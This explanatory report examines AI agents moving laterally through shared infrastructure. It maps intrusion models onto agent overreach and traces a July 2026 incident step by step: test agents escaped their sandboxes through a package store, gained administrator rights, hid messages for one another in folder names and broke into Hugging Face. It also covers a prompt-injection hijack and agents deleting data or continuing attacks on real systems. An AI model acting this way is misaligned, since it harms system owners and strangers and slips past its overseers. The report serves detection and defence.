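# Lateral movement by AI agents in shared infrastructure: what intrusion research offers for detecting it

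## What lateral movement is and how an AI agent comes to do it

In computer security, lateral movement means going from one system to others in the same or a connected environment after gaining initial access. Intruders do it because the first machine they enter is rarely the one they want. An employee tricked by a fraudulent email may keep nothing valuable on their laptop, but the laptop connects to a file server that may hold a password for the customer database. Security researchers have studied lateral movement for decades.

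AI agents can now move between systems in the same way without an intruder directing them. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a command line, a web browser or a cloud account. While working on a narrow task, an agent can come across a password, a shared service or an open network path and use it to enter a system that nobody asked it to touch. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to their test.

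### How security researchers define it

MITRE, a US non-profit whose ATT&CK catalogue lists intruders' goals and methods, defines lateral movement as the techniques that adversaries use to enter and control remote systems on a network. Some of these techniques exploit software flaws, but many are less conspicuous and may not break anything. An intruder can log in with a valid account, present a stolen access token, alter files in a shared folder, or send commands through the tools that an organisation uses to install software.

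*LMDG* (2025), a paper on building datasets for detection research, criticises that definition as too vague for an effective detector and adds the condition that control of one system must enable access to the next. Under this rule, an intruder who takes a key from one machine and uses it to open another has moved laterally, but one who gets into five machines by separate routes has not. *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) searched login records from the file-storage company Dropbox for actors who switch to credentials other than their own and eventually reach a machine that their original credentials did not open.

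All of this literature assumes an adversary, and an agent repairing a server is not one. The movement can be described without the motive, so the lack of an adversary matters less than the choice of definition. Suppose an agent's account happens to have access to a neighbouring team's systems, and the agent enters one. It has used its own credentials on a machine it could have entered all along, so neither of the signs of lateral movement described in *Hopper* appears. MITRE's definition covers this case, apart from the word "adversary", and its broader sense is the useful one for agents.

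Agents also differ from attackers in how they get their first foothold. *On fair and realistic performance evaluations for graph-based lateral movement detectors* (2026) lists the usual ways attackers get one: deceiving someone, reusing stolen credentials or exploiting a flaw. An agent needs none of these, because its owner gives it access along with the task.

### Credentials, sandboxes and shared services

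A credential is a password, key or token that proves an identity to a system. A token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password, and it often works only for a limited time or set of actions. Many systems accept a token from whoever holds it, without checking how the holder got it. A service account is an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person. Agents commonly run under a service account or the account of the user who started them.

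A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. Few sandboxes are completely sealed, because coding agents need to download software components for most of their work. A cluster is a group of machines that management software runs as a single pool. The software places each job wherever there is room, so jobs from different teams may run on the same hardware. A workload is any such job or other program running on the machines. Shared infrastructure is the set of services that many workloads use: the clusters, the package stores from which programs fetch components, the build systems that turn code into running software, and the secret stores that hand out credentials.

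### Assigned scope, permitted access and reachable access

Three sets describe where an agent may, can and could go. In the ordinary case each lies inside the next:

assigned scope ⊆ permitted access ⊆ reachable access

The assigned scope is the systems, data and actions that the task's owner meant the agent to use. It is the hardest of the three to write down. Conventional software has access rules that allow or refuse each action, whereas an agent gets most of its authority from ordinary language. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the idea precise with an "authorization contract", which consists of the instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions that lie outside the authorization. In one of the paper's cases, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent posts some of the user's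 sensitive code in a forum reply and then reports the correct fix. The researchers score task completion and compliance with the contract separately, so they count this as a completed task and a broken contract.

Permitted access is what the agent can technically do using only the credentials issued to it. It is often wider than the assigned scope. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives the examples of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Organisations grant such access to save trouble. In one of the guidance's scenarios, the organisation reviews the permissions only once, when it deploys the agent.

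Reachable access is what the agent could get to by chaining found credentials, shared services and software flaws. An owner can estimate it by starting from the agent's permitted access, adding every system that credentials found there would open, and searching those systems the same way until nothing new turns up. *The epidemiology of lateral movement* (2019) maps part of this for human intruders, using a graph with an arrow from one system to another wherever the first system's local administrator accounts have privileges on the second. The paper then considers active sessions, because people who log in to a machine can leave usable credentials on it, and these are the main source of credentials for powerful network-wide accounts. Undiscovered software flaws open routes that no map includes, so an owner can estimate reachable access but not list it completely.

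The nesting holds only if the owner has given the agent what it needs for its job. If a password has expired or a file is missing, part of the assigned scope lies outside permitted access, and the agent gets an error. Several of the documented cases begin with such an error.

### Two ways to overreach

An agent overuses permitted access when it uses access that it holds but that its owner did not mean it to use. This can look harmless. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes action overreach, such as telephoning an airport when the task did not call for it, from data overreach, such as reading someone's bank activity to help with a travel budget. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, give a more damaging example. They asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files, two of which were junk.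 Three of the four also deleted a backup that held the only copy of the production credentials. Under their formal definition, an action is overeager if it falls outside the authorized set and either changes something or reads from a predefined list of sensitive places, so reading an ordinary file does not count.

Permission checks don't stop the agent here, because it already has the permissions it needs. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left unauthorized actions technically possible in their test environment, and agents took at least one in 19.2% of 6,864 runs.

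An agent can also gain access that no one gave it, by using a credential it has found, exploiting a flaw or getting round a restriction. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases with and without new access. Its model Claude used access it already had to submit a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In other cases it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. OpenAI's agents left one another messages in a package store using a credential that OpenAI had issued to them, and later exploited a flaw in the store to obtain administrator rights.

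The two call for different defences. Narrower permissions directly limit overuse, but they do not remove a key that somebody left in a file or fix a flaw in a package store.

### A staging server and a production key

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair its staging server, the copy of a web service where engineers test changes before customers see them. The agent runs under a service account that can log in to the staging server and read the company's whole code repository, although the agent needs only one folder for the job.

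| Step | What the agent does | Where the action lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logs in to the staging server and reads the error log | Inside the assigned scope |
| 2 | Restarts the service; the staging database rejects the server's password | Inside the assigned scope |
| 3 | Searches other teams' folders for a password that works | Outside the assigned scope, inside permitted access |
| 4 | Opens a deployment file and finds a key to the production database | Outside the assigned scope, inside permitted access |
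| 5 | Logs in to the production database with that key | Outside permitted access, inside reachable access |
| 6 | Copies the missing settings to staging, sees the service start and reports success | Outside permitted access, inside reachable access |

The agent leaves its assigned scope at step 3 and exceeds its permitted access at step 5. The database will accept the key the agent found, but nobody issued that key to the agent, so finding it does not widen the agent's permitted access. At step 5 the agent also moves laterally into production. This move meets the strict definitions as well as the broad one, because the agent uses a credential that is not its own, enters a database it could not access before, and gets there through its access to another system.

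The only failed login in the sequence is at step 2, when the agent is still doing its job, and everything afterwards succeeds. The agent's only goal throughout is a working staging server. The opening steps closely resemble a real case described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in which an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking anyone, began searching configuration files for other tokens.

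If the agent at step 6 had deleted something instead of copying it, the company might have had little time to react. lifeof_jer reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a coding agent erased a company's production database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds, with one call to the infrastructure provider.

### Directed, hijacked and drifting agents

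A database log that shows a valid key and a successful login is compatible with three quite different situations.

In one, a person directs the agent to attack. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes malicious actors who use AI models to automate reconnaissance and develop attack tools. Such an agent may never leave its assigned scope, because its operator assigned the break-in.

In another, an outsider hijacks an agent that is working for someone else, usually through prompt injection, which means planting text in a web page, file or message that the agent reads as an instruction. Schneider (2026), in *AI agents as attack pivots*, treats this as a third class of lateral movement, alongside network-based and credential-based movement. The attacker needs only some influence over an agent that already has legitimate connections to several systems, not a network path or a stolen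 credential. His main example is Cline, an AI coding assistant. In February 2026, a security researcher disclosed that text in the title of a public bug report could take over the agent that sorted Cline's reports, and that an attacker could use this to obtain the token for publishing Cline's software. Eight days later, someone used a compromised publishing token to release an altered version, which stayed available for about eight hours. Schneider thinks it very likely, though not established, that the attacker followed the demonstrated route. The case does not fit his category perfectly, because the demonstrated route ends in the theft of a token, which is credential-based movement.

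In the remaining situation there is no attacker, and the agent drifts out of its scope while pursuing its task. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) reconstructs an incident in which an agent took the word "continue" as permission to install software. It went from project-level changes to system-wide ones and then attempted administrator operations, without checking its authority at any step. A person noticed and stopped it after twelve minutes, and a later review found 107 unauthorized directories. Drift can also affect strangers. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an August 2026 news report about an assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list.

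The subject here is the drifting agent, referred to as an overreaching agent. The term covers somewhat more than the overeager behaviour that Qu and colleagues measure, because they exclude sandbox escapes and an overreaching agent may well escape a sandbox. Anthropic's post on auto mode lists four separate reasons for dangerous actions: overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection, and a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues a goal of its own. The first two are drift, so "overreaching agent" does not mean a misaligned model in this sense. When Anthropic wrote the post, it had not seen a model with its own goal in practice. In September 2026 it called its models' conduct misaligned after they had taken harmful actions on real systems during security exercises, but it added that the models had pursued no aim other than solving the exercises and in some cases had tried to stop the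 task.

Drift is common even without an attack. In matched comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, agents exceeded their authorization in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% under malicious injections. These rates don't measure damage, which could be greater in an attack because the attacker can choose the target.

Defenders struggle to interpret an agent's actions because the reason for an action is seldom recorded with it. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that a call from an agent to a tool carries no verifiable reference to the consent or policy decision that justified it. The Australian Signals Directorate notes in its guidance that hijacked agents act under a trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and detection takes longer. This is also true of an agent that drifts within its permissions. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator needs the task the agent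 had and the text it read, and login records contain neither.

### What shared infrastructure adds

Two teams' sandboxes may have no network connection to each other but fetch components from the same package store. If an agent in one sandbox can write to the store and a program in the other reads what it wrote, the store is a route between them, even though a network diagram would show them as separate. A service that many workloads trust connects workloads that their owners meant to keep apart. If a hundred otherwise isolated workloads can all read and write to a single store, it connects all 4,950 pairs of them.

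Besides files, deployment tools and credentials can connect workloads. A deployment tool can send commands to every machine it manages, so controlling the tool is close to controlling the machines. In its guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate warns against keys that organisations leave unchanged or share across several agents, and against weak separation between agent environments, which lets a problem in one spread to others. Shared keys also make investigation harder, because the log records which key was used but not which workload used it.

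Shared infrastructure also makes honest mistakes easier. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that assumes a resource is a test copy when other people are using it. The two can look the same from inside a sandbox, so the agent may change or delete the resource while believing that its actions are still confined to the sandbox.

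## Models of intrusion applied to an agent that starts inside

Security teams plan much of their defence around models of how an intrusion unfolds. The best known are the kill chain, which divides an intrusion into stages, and MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Both describe an outsider working their way in. An overreaching agent starts inside, with an account its owner issued, so some parts of these models do not apply to it and others mean something different.

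### The kill chain

The term comes from US military doctrine, which breaks an attack on a target into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing it. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted the idea to computer intrusions. They worked at the defence company Lockheed Martin, which faced well-funded groups that spent years trying to steal sensitive information. Their model has seven stages:

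1. Reconnaissance: the intruder researches and selects targets, for example by collecting email addresses from conference websites.
2. Weaponization: the intruder packs a remote-control program and an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) into a file such as a PDF.
3. Delivery: the file reaches the target by email, through a website or on a USB drive.
4. Exploitation: the intruder's code runs, through a software flaw or because a user falls for a trick.
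5. Installation: the remote-control program settles on the machine, so that the intruder keeps access.
6. Command and control: the machine contacts a server that the intruder runs, and the intruder can now send it commands.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder does what they came to do, which is usually to steal data.

The intruder needs every stage to succeed, so in the paper's words "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary". Hutchins and colleagues add that groups that attack repeatedly reuse their tools, and each reuse gives defenders something to recognise. In March 2009 Lockheed Martin received three waves of malicious email, the third of which exploited a flaw in PowerPoint that neither Microsoft nor any defender knew about. Lockheed Martin still stopped the attack, because the senders had reused the backdoor from the first two waves and an internet address from the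 second.

Both arguments are weaker when the agent starts inside. Suppose defenders have an even chance of stopping an intruder at each stage, independently of the others. An intruder who must pass all seven stages succeeds with probability (1/2)⁷, or about 0.8%, while an agent that starts at the seventh succeeds half the time. For that last stage, the paper's chart of defences lists only audit logs to detect the intruder, limits on network capacity to slow them down and decoy systems to deceive them, with nothing to deny or disrupt their actions. An agent with a valid account also brings no malware or suspicious server address for defenders to recognise the next time.

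### Movement behind the perimeter

The kill chain has no separate stage for lateral movement. Hutchins and colleagues mention it within the seventh stage, as one thing an intruder may do with a machine they already control, so everything between the first infected laptop and the customer database falls into a single stage. The study notes *Unified Kill Chain* summarize the usual criticism that the model concentrates on malware and the network's perimeter, leaves out what happens behind it, and contains stages that attackers can bypass.

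Paul Pols answered this criticism with the Unified Kill Chain, which he developed in a master's thesis. Microsoft dates the work to 2017 and describes it as a collaboration with the security firm Fox-IT and Leiden University. The model combines the kill chain with ATT&CK in 18 stages. According to Packt's *The Unified Kill Chain*, Pols groups these into three parts: Initial Foothold, Network Propagation and Action on Objectives. The older model lacked Network Propagation. Pols also models pivoting, in which an intruder uses one system to reach others, because pivots are choke points where defenders can cut off an attack.

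Pols's advice to defenders also suits agents better. Defence based on the kill chain aims to stop an attack as early as possible, whereas Pols recommends layered defences that concentrate on the phases attackers use most often. The earliest point to stop an overreaching agent is when its owner starts it, but there is nothing wrong to detect yet. However, the Unified Kill Chain begins with an attacker gaining a foothold, which an agent already has, so the agent's activity starts in the model's second part.

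### ATT&CK's tactics and techniques

ATT&CK does not put its stages in a fixed order. A tactic is an intruder's goal, such as obtaining credentials, and a technique is a method of reaching it. MITRE's *Updates* (October 2026) introduced version 20, the current one. The part of ATT&CK that covers company networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 more specific sub-techniques and 703 strategies for detecting them. The release added techniques that involve AI, as well as an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

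Several of MITRE's lateral movement techniques matter most for agents. Remote Services means logging in to another system with a valid account, much as the agent did when it opened the production database with a key from a deployment file. Use Alternate Authentication Material means presenting something other than a password, such as a token or the cookie that keeps a user logged in to a website. Exploitation of Remote Services means exploiting flaws in another machine's software, and Software Deployment Tools means sending commands through central management systems.

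The fifth, Taint Shared Content, fits less well. An intruder adds malicious code to a file on a shared drive or in a code repository, and the code runs when somebody opens the file. OpenAI's agents also used a shared store, but they left messages for one another there. A defender who looks only for malicious code would miss the messages.

Intent is a larger problem for two of the tactics. In April 2026 MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment (*Updates*, April 2026). Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) defines Stealth as hiding malicious activity among normal operations, and Defense Impairment as disrupting security mechanisms, for example by disabling them or deleting logs. It says the split is based on the attacker's intent. If an agent deletes old security logs only to free disk space, the action still matches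 Defense Impairment exactly. Similarly, an agent that stays within its permissions blends in with normal operations, as in Stealth, because its activity is part of them.

A list of techniques also contains little information about who or what chose them. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) sorted the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. All 13,873 observations matched a category in version 18 of ATT&CK. Only 54 accounts used AI for lateral movement, but their average risk score was 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

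The account holder with the maximum score, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors each used. It stood out because it had built a system in which Claude chained the steps together and decided what to do next. VentureBeat reports that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign's tactical operations autonomously, against 30 targets. Guru and colleagues found no ATT&CK identifier for this kind of orchestration. An overreaching agent also chooses its own next step, and a list of its techniques would not show this.

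### What ATLAS adds

MITRE keeps a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026) that traditional models remain essential but do not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces. In autumn 2025 MITRE worked with the security company Zenity on techniques specific to agents. According to its *Updates* (2025), MITRE also began in the same release to grade techniques by the evidence behind them, using "feasible" for those that have worked in a research setting.

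The agent techniques include discovering how an agent is configured, taking credentials from that configuration and sending data out through the agent's tools. Zenity describes further additions in 2026, including harvesting credentials through an agent's tools. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 84 techniques in the November 2025 version of ATLAS, up from 66 a month earlier, and notes that MITRE kept adding agent techniques through February 2026.

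For an owner worried about overreach, these entries are a useful inventory of the places where an agent can reach credentials. But ATLAS describes someone attacking or misusing an AI system. In the catalogue's data file, MITRE presents the goals as those of an adversary who, for example, "is trying to run malicious code". Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, applied the catalogue to incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that acts without continuous human oversight, and looked for the choke points adversaries rely on. ATLAS covers an agent as a victim or a tool, but not one that crosses a boundary on its own initiative.

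### How each stage changes

The table goes through the kill chain's stages and ATT&CK's tactics from the point of view of the agent's owner.

| Stage or tactic | Vanishes, stays or changes | For an overreaching agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Vanishes | The owner tells the agent where to work. Any further searching happens inside and counts as discovery. |
| Weaponization; Resource Development | Changes | The agent prepares nothing in advance, but may write tools or open accounts in the middle of a task. |
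| Delivery; Initial Access | Vanishes | The owner supplies the access. |
| Exploitation; Execution | Changes | Running commands is the agent's job. Exploiting a flaw rarely is, so it remains a strong warning sign. |
| Installation; Persistence | Changes | The agent may leave a scheduled job or a saved key behind because the task seems to need it. |
| Privilege Escalation | Stays | The agent gains more rights on a system than its owner gave it. |
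| Stealth | Changes | The agent looks legitimate because its account is legitimate. |
| Defense Impairment | Changes | The agent may switch off a control that blocks its task. |
| Credential Access | Stays | The agent searches files and settings for keys that work. |
| Discovery | Stays | The agent explores its surroundings, as it also does in ordinary work. |
| Lateral Movement | Stays | The agent enters another system, with or without new credentials. |
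| Collection | Changes | Reading data is routine, so the warning sign is data that the task does not require. |
| Command and Control | Changes | The owner already has a channel to the agent. The unexpected channel may be notes left for other agents. |
| Exfiltration | Changes | Data may leave as a side effect, for example in a question posted to a forum. |
| Actions on Objectives; Impact | Changes | The objective is the owner's own task, and any damage is incidental. |

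The tactics that still apply to an agent that starts inside come from the middle of an intrusion, which the original kill chain covers least. Discovery is weak evidence of intrusion by itself, because a coding agent may explore folders hundreds of times a day for good reasons. Credential access is better evidence, because few tasks require an agent to search for keys that belong to someone else.

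### A malicious agent for comparison

The middle stages of a malicious intrusion run by an agent can look much the same. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators who targeted about fifty organisations with Claude's help. At a retail company, the group got into production systems, reached internal hosts and showed that it could modify the live environment.

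Anthropic reports that the group's hands-on intrusions followed a pattern. The operators got in through automated exploitation, weak or harvested credentials, or exposed consoles. Claude then listed the machines on the internal network and gained further access by reusing credentials and using exposed management interfaces. It collected more credentials and data, copied material to the operators' servers and used what it had found to enter the next machine.

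The agent repairing the staging server went through middle steps similar to GTG-10007's, but it began and ended differently. GTG-10007 had to gain access, sent data to its own servers, and kept target lists and harvested credentials from one session to the next. The repair agent had access from the start and stopped when the service ran again. A defender can see two of these differences, the copying of data and the failure to stop, only after the lateral movement has happened.

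### Assumptions about the intruder

These models share five assumptions: the intruder comes from outside, means harm, hides, works at human speed and leaves no record of their reasoning. An overreaching agent always violates some of these assumptions and only sometimes violates the others.

An agent that starts inside its owner's infrastructure is an outside intruder only to third parties, so the kill chain can describe an attack on them even when it fails for the owner. *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, discusses three incidents that Anthropic found when it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. In one, Claude was working on a security exercise and found a document telling developers to install a software package that did not exist on the public registry. Claude created a malicious package under that name and uploaded it. The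 package was live for about an hour and reached 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company whose scanner routinely installs and examines new packages. Claude's code took credentials there and used them to move laterally through the company's network. To that company, Claude was an outside intruder, and delivery, exploitation and the other early stages of the kill chain all applied.

Hostile intent is missing from overreach by definition, and this can distort how an organisation ranks its risks. Guru and colleagues discuss a traditional formula:

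risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

Multiplying the factors gives a risk of zero if any one of them is zero. The scores are added instead, partly to deal with cases such as an inexperienced user who produces working attack code by accident. The user's intent is effectively zero, but the code is still dangerous. Similarly, an organisation that multiplies the factors and counts only hostile actors as threats would give a risk of zero to an agent about to delete a production database.

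It is less clear whether an agent will hide its actions. An agent that considers its actions part of the job has no reason to conceal them, and the repair agent openly reported success. But MITRE notes that using legitimate credentials with a system's own tools can be stealthier than using an intruder's own software, and an overreaching agent often works this way. An agent might also conceal a step that it expects its owner to reject, so defenders can't rely on openness. Not all attackers hide, either. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports Google's finding that automated AI attack tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave noisy traces.

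Hutchins and colleagues could reasonably assume that intruders worked at human speed, because the malware they observed needed manual control, with "hands on the keyboard". Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers shifting to autonomous multi-agent systems, and the attack that Otto covers had no human in the loop at any stage. In one criminal operation that Anthropic disrupted, the intruders went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. Overreaching agents can be just as fast, and one deleted a company's database in nine seconds. But an agent that waits for a build to finish or a person to reply may look as slow as an employee, so an alarm based on speed alone will miss some cases.

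The failure of the last assumption helps defenders most. Agents usually write out some of their reasoning, and the software that runs them can keep it along with every command. Anthropic discovered its three incidents by reading such transcripts, but it found the earliest break-in, from April 2026, only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's disclosure that summer. Transcripts may also be incomplete. Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, insists that companies must be able to read a model's reasoning but warns that doing so is not dependable, because nobody yet knows how to make models' outputs consistently faithful. The organisation that an agent breaks into usually has no transcript and must work from its own logs, as it would with a human intruder.

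### The careless insider

One model for an agent that starts inside and means no harm is the employee who causes damage by accident. In 2013 the CERT Insider Threat Center at Carnegie Mellon University published a study of unintentional insider threats. It defined such an insider as a current or former employee, contractor or business partner with authorized access who, through action or inaction and without malicious intent, causes harm or substantially raises the chance of serious harm later. Its cases included people who sent information to the wrong place, fell for a fraudulent email or lost a laptop.

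Apart from the reference to employment, the definition describes an overreaching agent well. It starts from authorized access and does not require a motive. It also counts inaction and increased risk, so it covers an agent that leaves a production key in a shared folder, even if nobody uses the key. Earlier work on insiders fits less well. Hutchins and colleagues cite two stage-based models of insider threats from 2009, but one covers malicious insiders and the other employee computer crime.

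The comparison with careless employees weakens when the agent gains access that nobody gave it. Such employees lose things and click on malicious links, but they do not normally respond to a login error by finding a flaw in a package store and making themselves its administrator. An agent that does this is more like a skilled employee who knowingly breaks a rule to finish a job. CERT's explanations for human mistakes also apply only in part. People make mistakes partly because of fatigue and stress, which a company can reduce with better working conditions. An agent does not get tired, but unclear instructions or missing permissions can cause it to make mistakes, as they can with people.

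### Insider, intruder or misaligned model

Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, applies insider-threat thinking to all AI models. Without claiming that models are malicious, he argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under someone else's control. Companies have decades of practice in handling such people by establishing identities, limiting privileges, logging activity and setting boundaries. He wants the controls to sit outside the model, following a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to tamper with the mechanisms that enforce its permissions. He also wants an authorized person to always be able to stop a model mid-task. Nadella explicitly sets aside "the hard problem of alignment", so his approach does not depend on knowing why an agent left its scope.

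McKerchar arrives at similar measures by arguing that an attacker's methods are the same whether a human or an AI agent is behind them, and that "the controls that stop one stop the other". In the three Anthropic incidents, Claude exploited weak passwords, reused credentials and services that required no login, all of which security teams already know how to fix. The argument is convincing for prevention, because a strong password keeps out an agent as well as it does a human attacker, but less so for detection. Many detection methods look for malware, a foothold or unfamiliar behaviour, and an agent in its owner's network may show none of these.

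Someone who sees overreach as a failure of alignment would say that both approaches leave the cause unaddressed. They would blame a model that pursues its task by means its owner would have refused, and say that a better model would have stopped and asked. McKerchar's own article contains evidence for this view. The three incidents involved three models, all with access to real systems. The oldest, Opus 4.7, realised that it had reached production systems and kept attacking. Mythos 5 reasoned that it was on the open internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal model, concluded that the target was real and stopped. McKerchar accepts that alignment has become an operational security concern, but he would still use fixed controls wherever possible.

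The three incidents happened in different circumstances, so they are not a controlled comparison, but access controls alone cannot explain why one model stopped and another carried on. The views also conflict less than they seem to, because controls limit what an agent can reach, while training affects how often it tries to go further. An owner with the transcripts can use both views by looking for the point where a model recognises that a system is real or off limits and checking what it does next.

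## The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents, step by step

OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside researchers have each published an account of the July 2026 intrusion, and together these trace the agents' path from one system to the next. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each task names a target program and a flaw in it. The agent must break in through that flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Each task therefore included an attack, but only on the named program and through the named flaw.

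Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access. It could install software components from Artifactory, a JFrog package store that OpenAI ran on its internal network. Artifactory could reach the internet because it had to download the packages. The two models involved were an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also use. OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability, so it ran both without the filters that block dangerous hacking activity in its products.

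### Notes in the package store

The agents' misuse of the store began in training runs, two months before the intrusion. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them and failed, but incidentally wrote a file to the store. On May 12, another agent was missing a protein database file. According to OpenAI, it guessed that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own.

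These agents gained no new access. OpenAI had given many workloads the same Artifactory credential, which let them write to the store, so the agents overused permitted access when they left the notes. The nearest ATT&CK tactic is Command and Control, but it fits poorly because an agent asking strangers for a file is not directing anything.

On May 26, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory, the package store they could already access, to make it send requests to addresses they chose. This, along with information in the notes, gave them indirect access to the internet. ATT&CK also classifies such relaying under Command and Control. Other agents in an unrelated workload, which had limited web access through a separate service, found six exposed Hugging Face tokens the same day and used them to set up a relay on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July intrusion,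 but agents were using strangers' Hugging Face credentials well before anyone noticed a break-in.

On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym found a flaw in the way Artifactory renewed access tokens. Starting with only the ordinary shared credential, they used the flaw to gain administrator rights (Privilege Escalation in ATT&CK's terms). Thirteen minutes later they created an administrator account (Persistence), and by June 29 they were running commands on Artifactory's server (Execution). They now controlled a service that many of OpenAI's research workloads relied on.

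The agents' activity overloaded the store, which stopped working late on July 4. Over the next two days, OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the paths that the agents had exploited. The rebuild also erased the notes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the rebuild under July 8, but the company's technical report, which gives times to the minute, puts the new store online at 01:16 UTC on July 6.

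The rebuild could not undo what the research model had already learned. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of that model's training to June 11, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. By then, agents were already exchanging notes and reaching the internet through the store.

### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

OpenAI resumed its tests on July 7. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt store came online, agents used it to reach a public website. The table lists the main hops from there, with all times in UTC.

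| When | Access the agents held | What they gained | ATT&CK tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 8 | Package installation through the rebuilt store | Indirect internet access | Command and Control |
| July 8 | The same | A message board linking separate sandboxes | Command and Control |
| July 9 | Ordinary rights in a sandbox | Full control of the virtual machine hosting it | Privilege Escalation |
| July 9 | Indirect internet access | Commands on a sandbox that another company's customer had rented | Initial Access for that customer; Resource Development for the attack on Hugging Face |
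| July 10 | Internet access | 14 Hugging Face user credentials | Reconnaissance |
| July 11, 04:38 | Write access as Hugging Face users | Credentials from a production server | Initial Access; Credential Access |
| July 11, 16:07 | The same | Commands on production workers, eventually 41 of them | Execution |
| July 11, evening | Commands on a worker | Full control of the machine beneath it | Privilege Escalation |
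| July 11–12, around midnight | A worker's service account | An administrator's view of a cluster | Credential Access; Lateral Movement |
| July 12, early | Credentials and access from the workers | A privileged container in another cluster | Lateral Movement; Execution |
| July 12–13 | Harvested production credentials | The corporate network, private code and test data | Lateral Movement; Collection; Exfiltration |

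Reconnaissance and Initial Access, which drop out of the picture for an agent's owner, return here because the agents were outsiders to Hugging Face.

#### The message board

Removing the shared credential did not stop the agents from communicating. They still needed to install packages, and the minimal permissions for that also let them create folders in the store's cache. An agent could put a message in a folder's name for another agent to read.

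Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) carried out the outside investigation for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, traced the main board to a single agent that had concluded its task was impossible. The agent had already discovered that it could create folders and had noticed other agents using the same store, so it named a folder with a request for ideas. OpenAI dates the first message to 16:01 on July 8, and Wijk and colleagues date it to about 23:00. The agent experimented for about seven hours before it asked for help, so OpenAI probably counted the agent's first test folder as the first message.

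Within three hours of that request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They shared credentials, programs and partial results, and soon developed rules. An agent could claim a piece of shared equipment, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. Some agents set up personal mailboxes. On July 13, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, several began signing their messages cryptographically. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active.

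The rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed only about 40 seconds for objections, and took the silence as consent. OpenAI quotes another agent complaining that a peer had ignored requests to pause and was blocking its queue. The Command and Control tactic fits the July board better than it fits the May notes, because agents were now giving and following instructions. But in that tactic an attacker is at the other end of the channel, and here there were only other agents, most of them with different tasks.

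#### The rented sandbox

On July 9, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machines that hosted their sandboxes. The second agent tried to reach the internet from there, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. It then got out by exploiting Artifactory.

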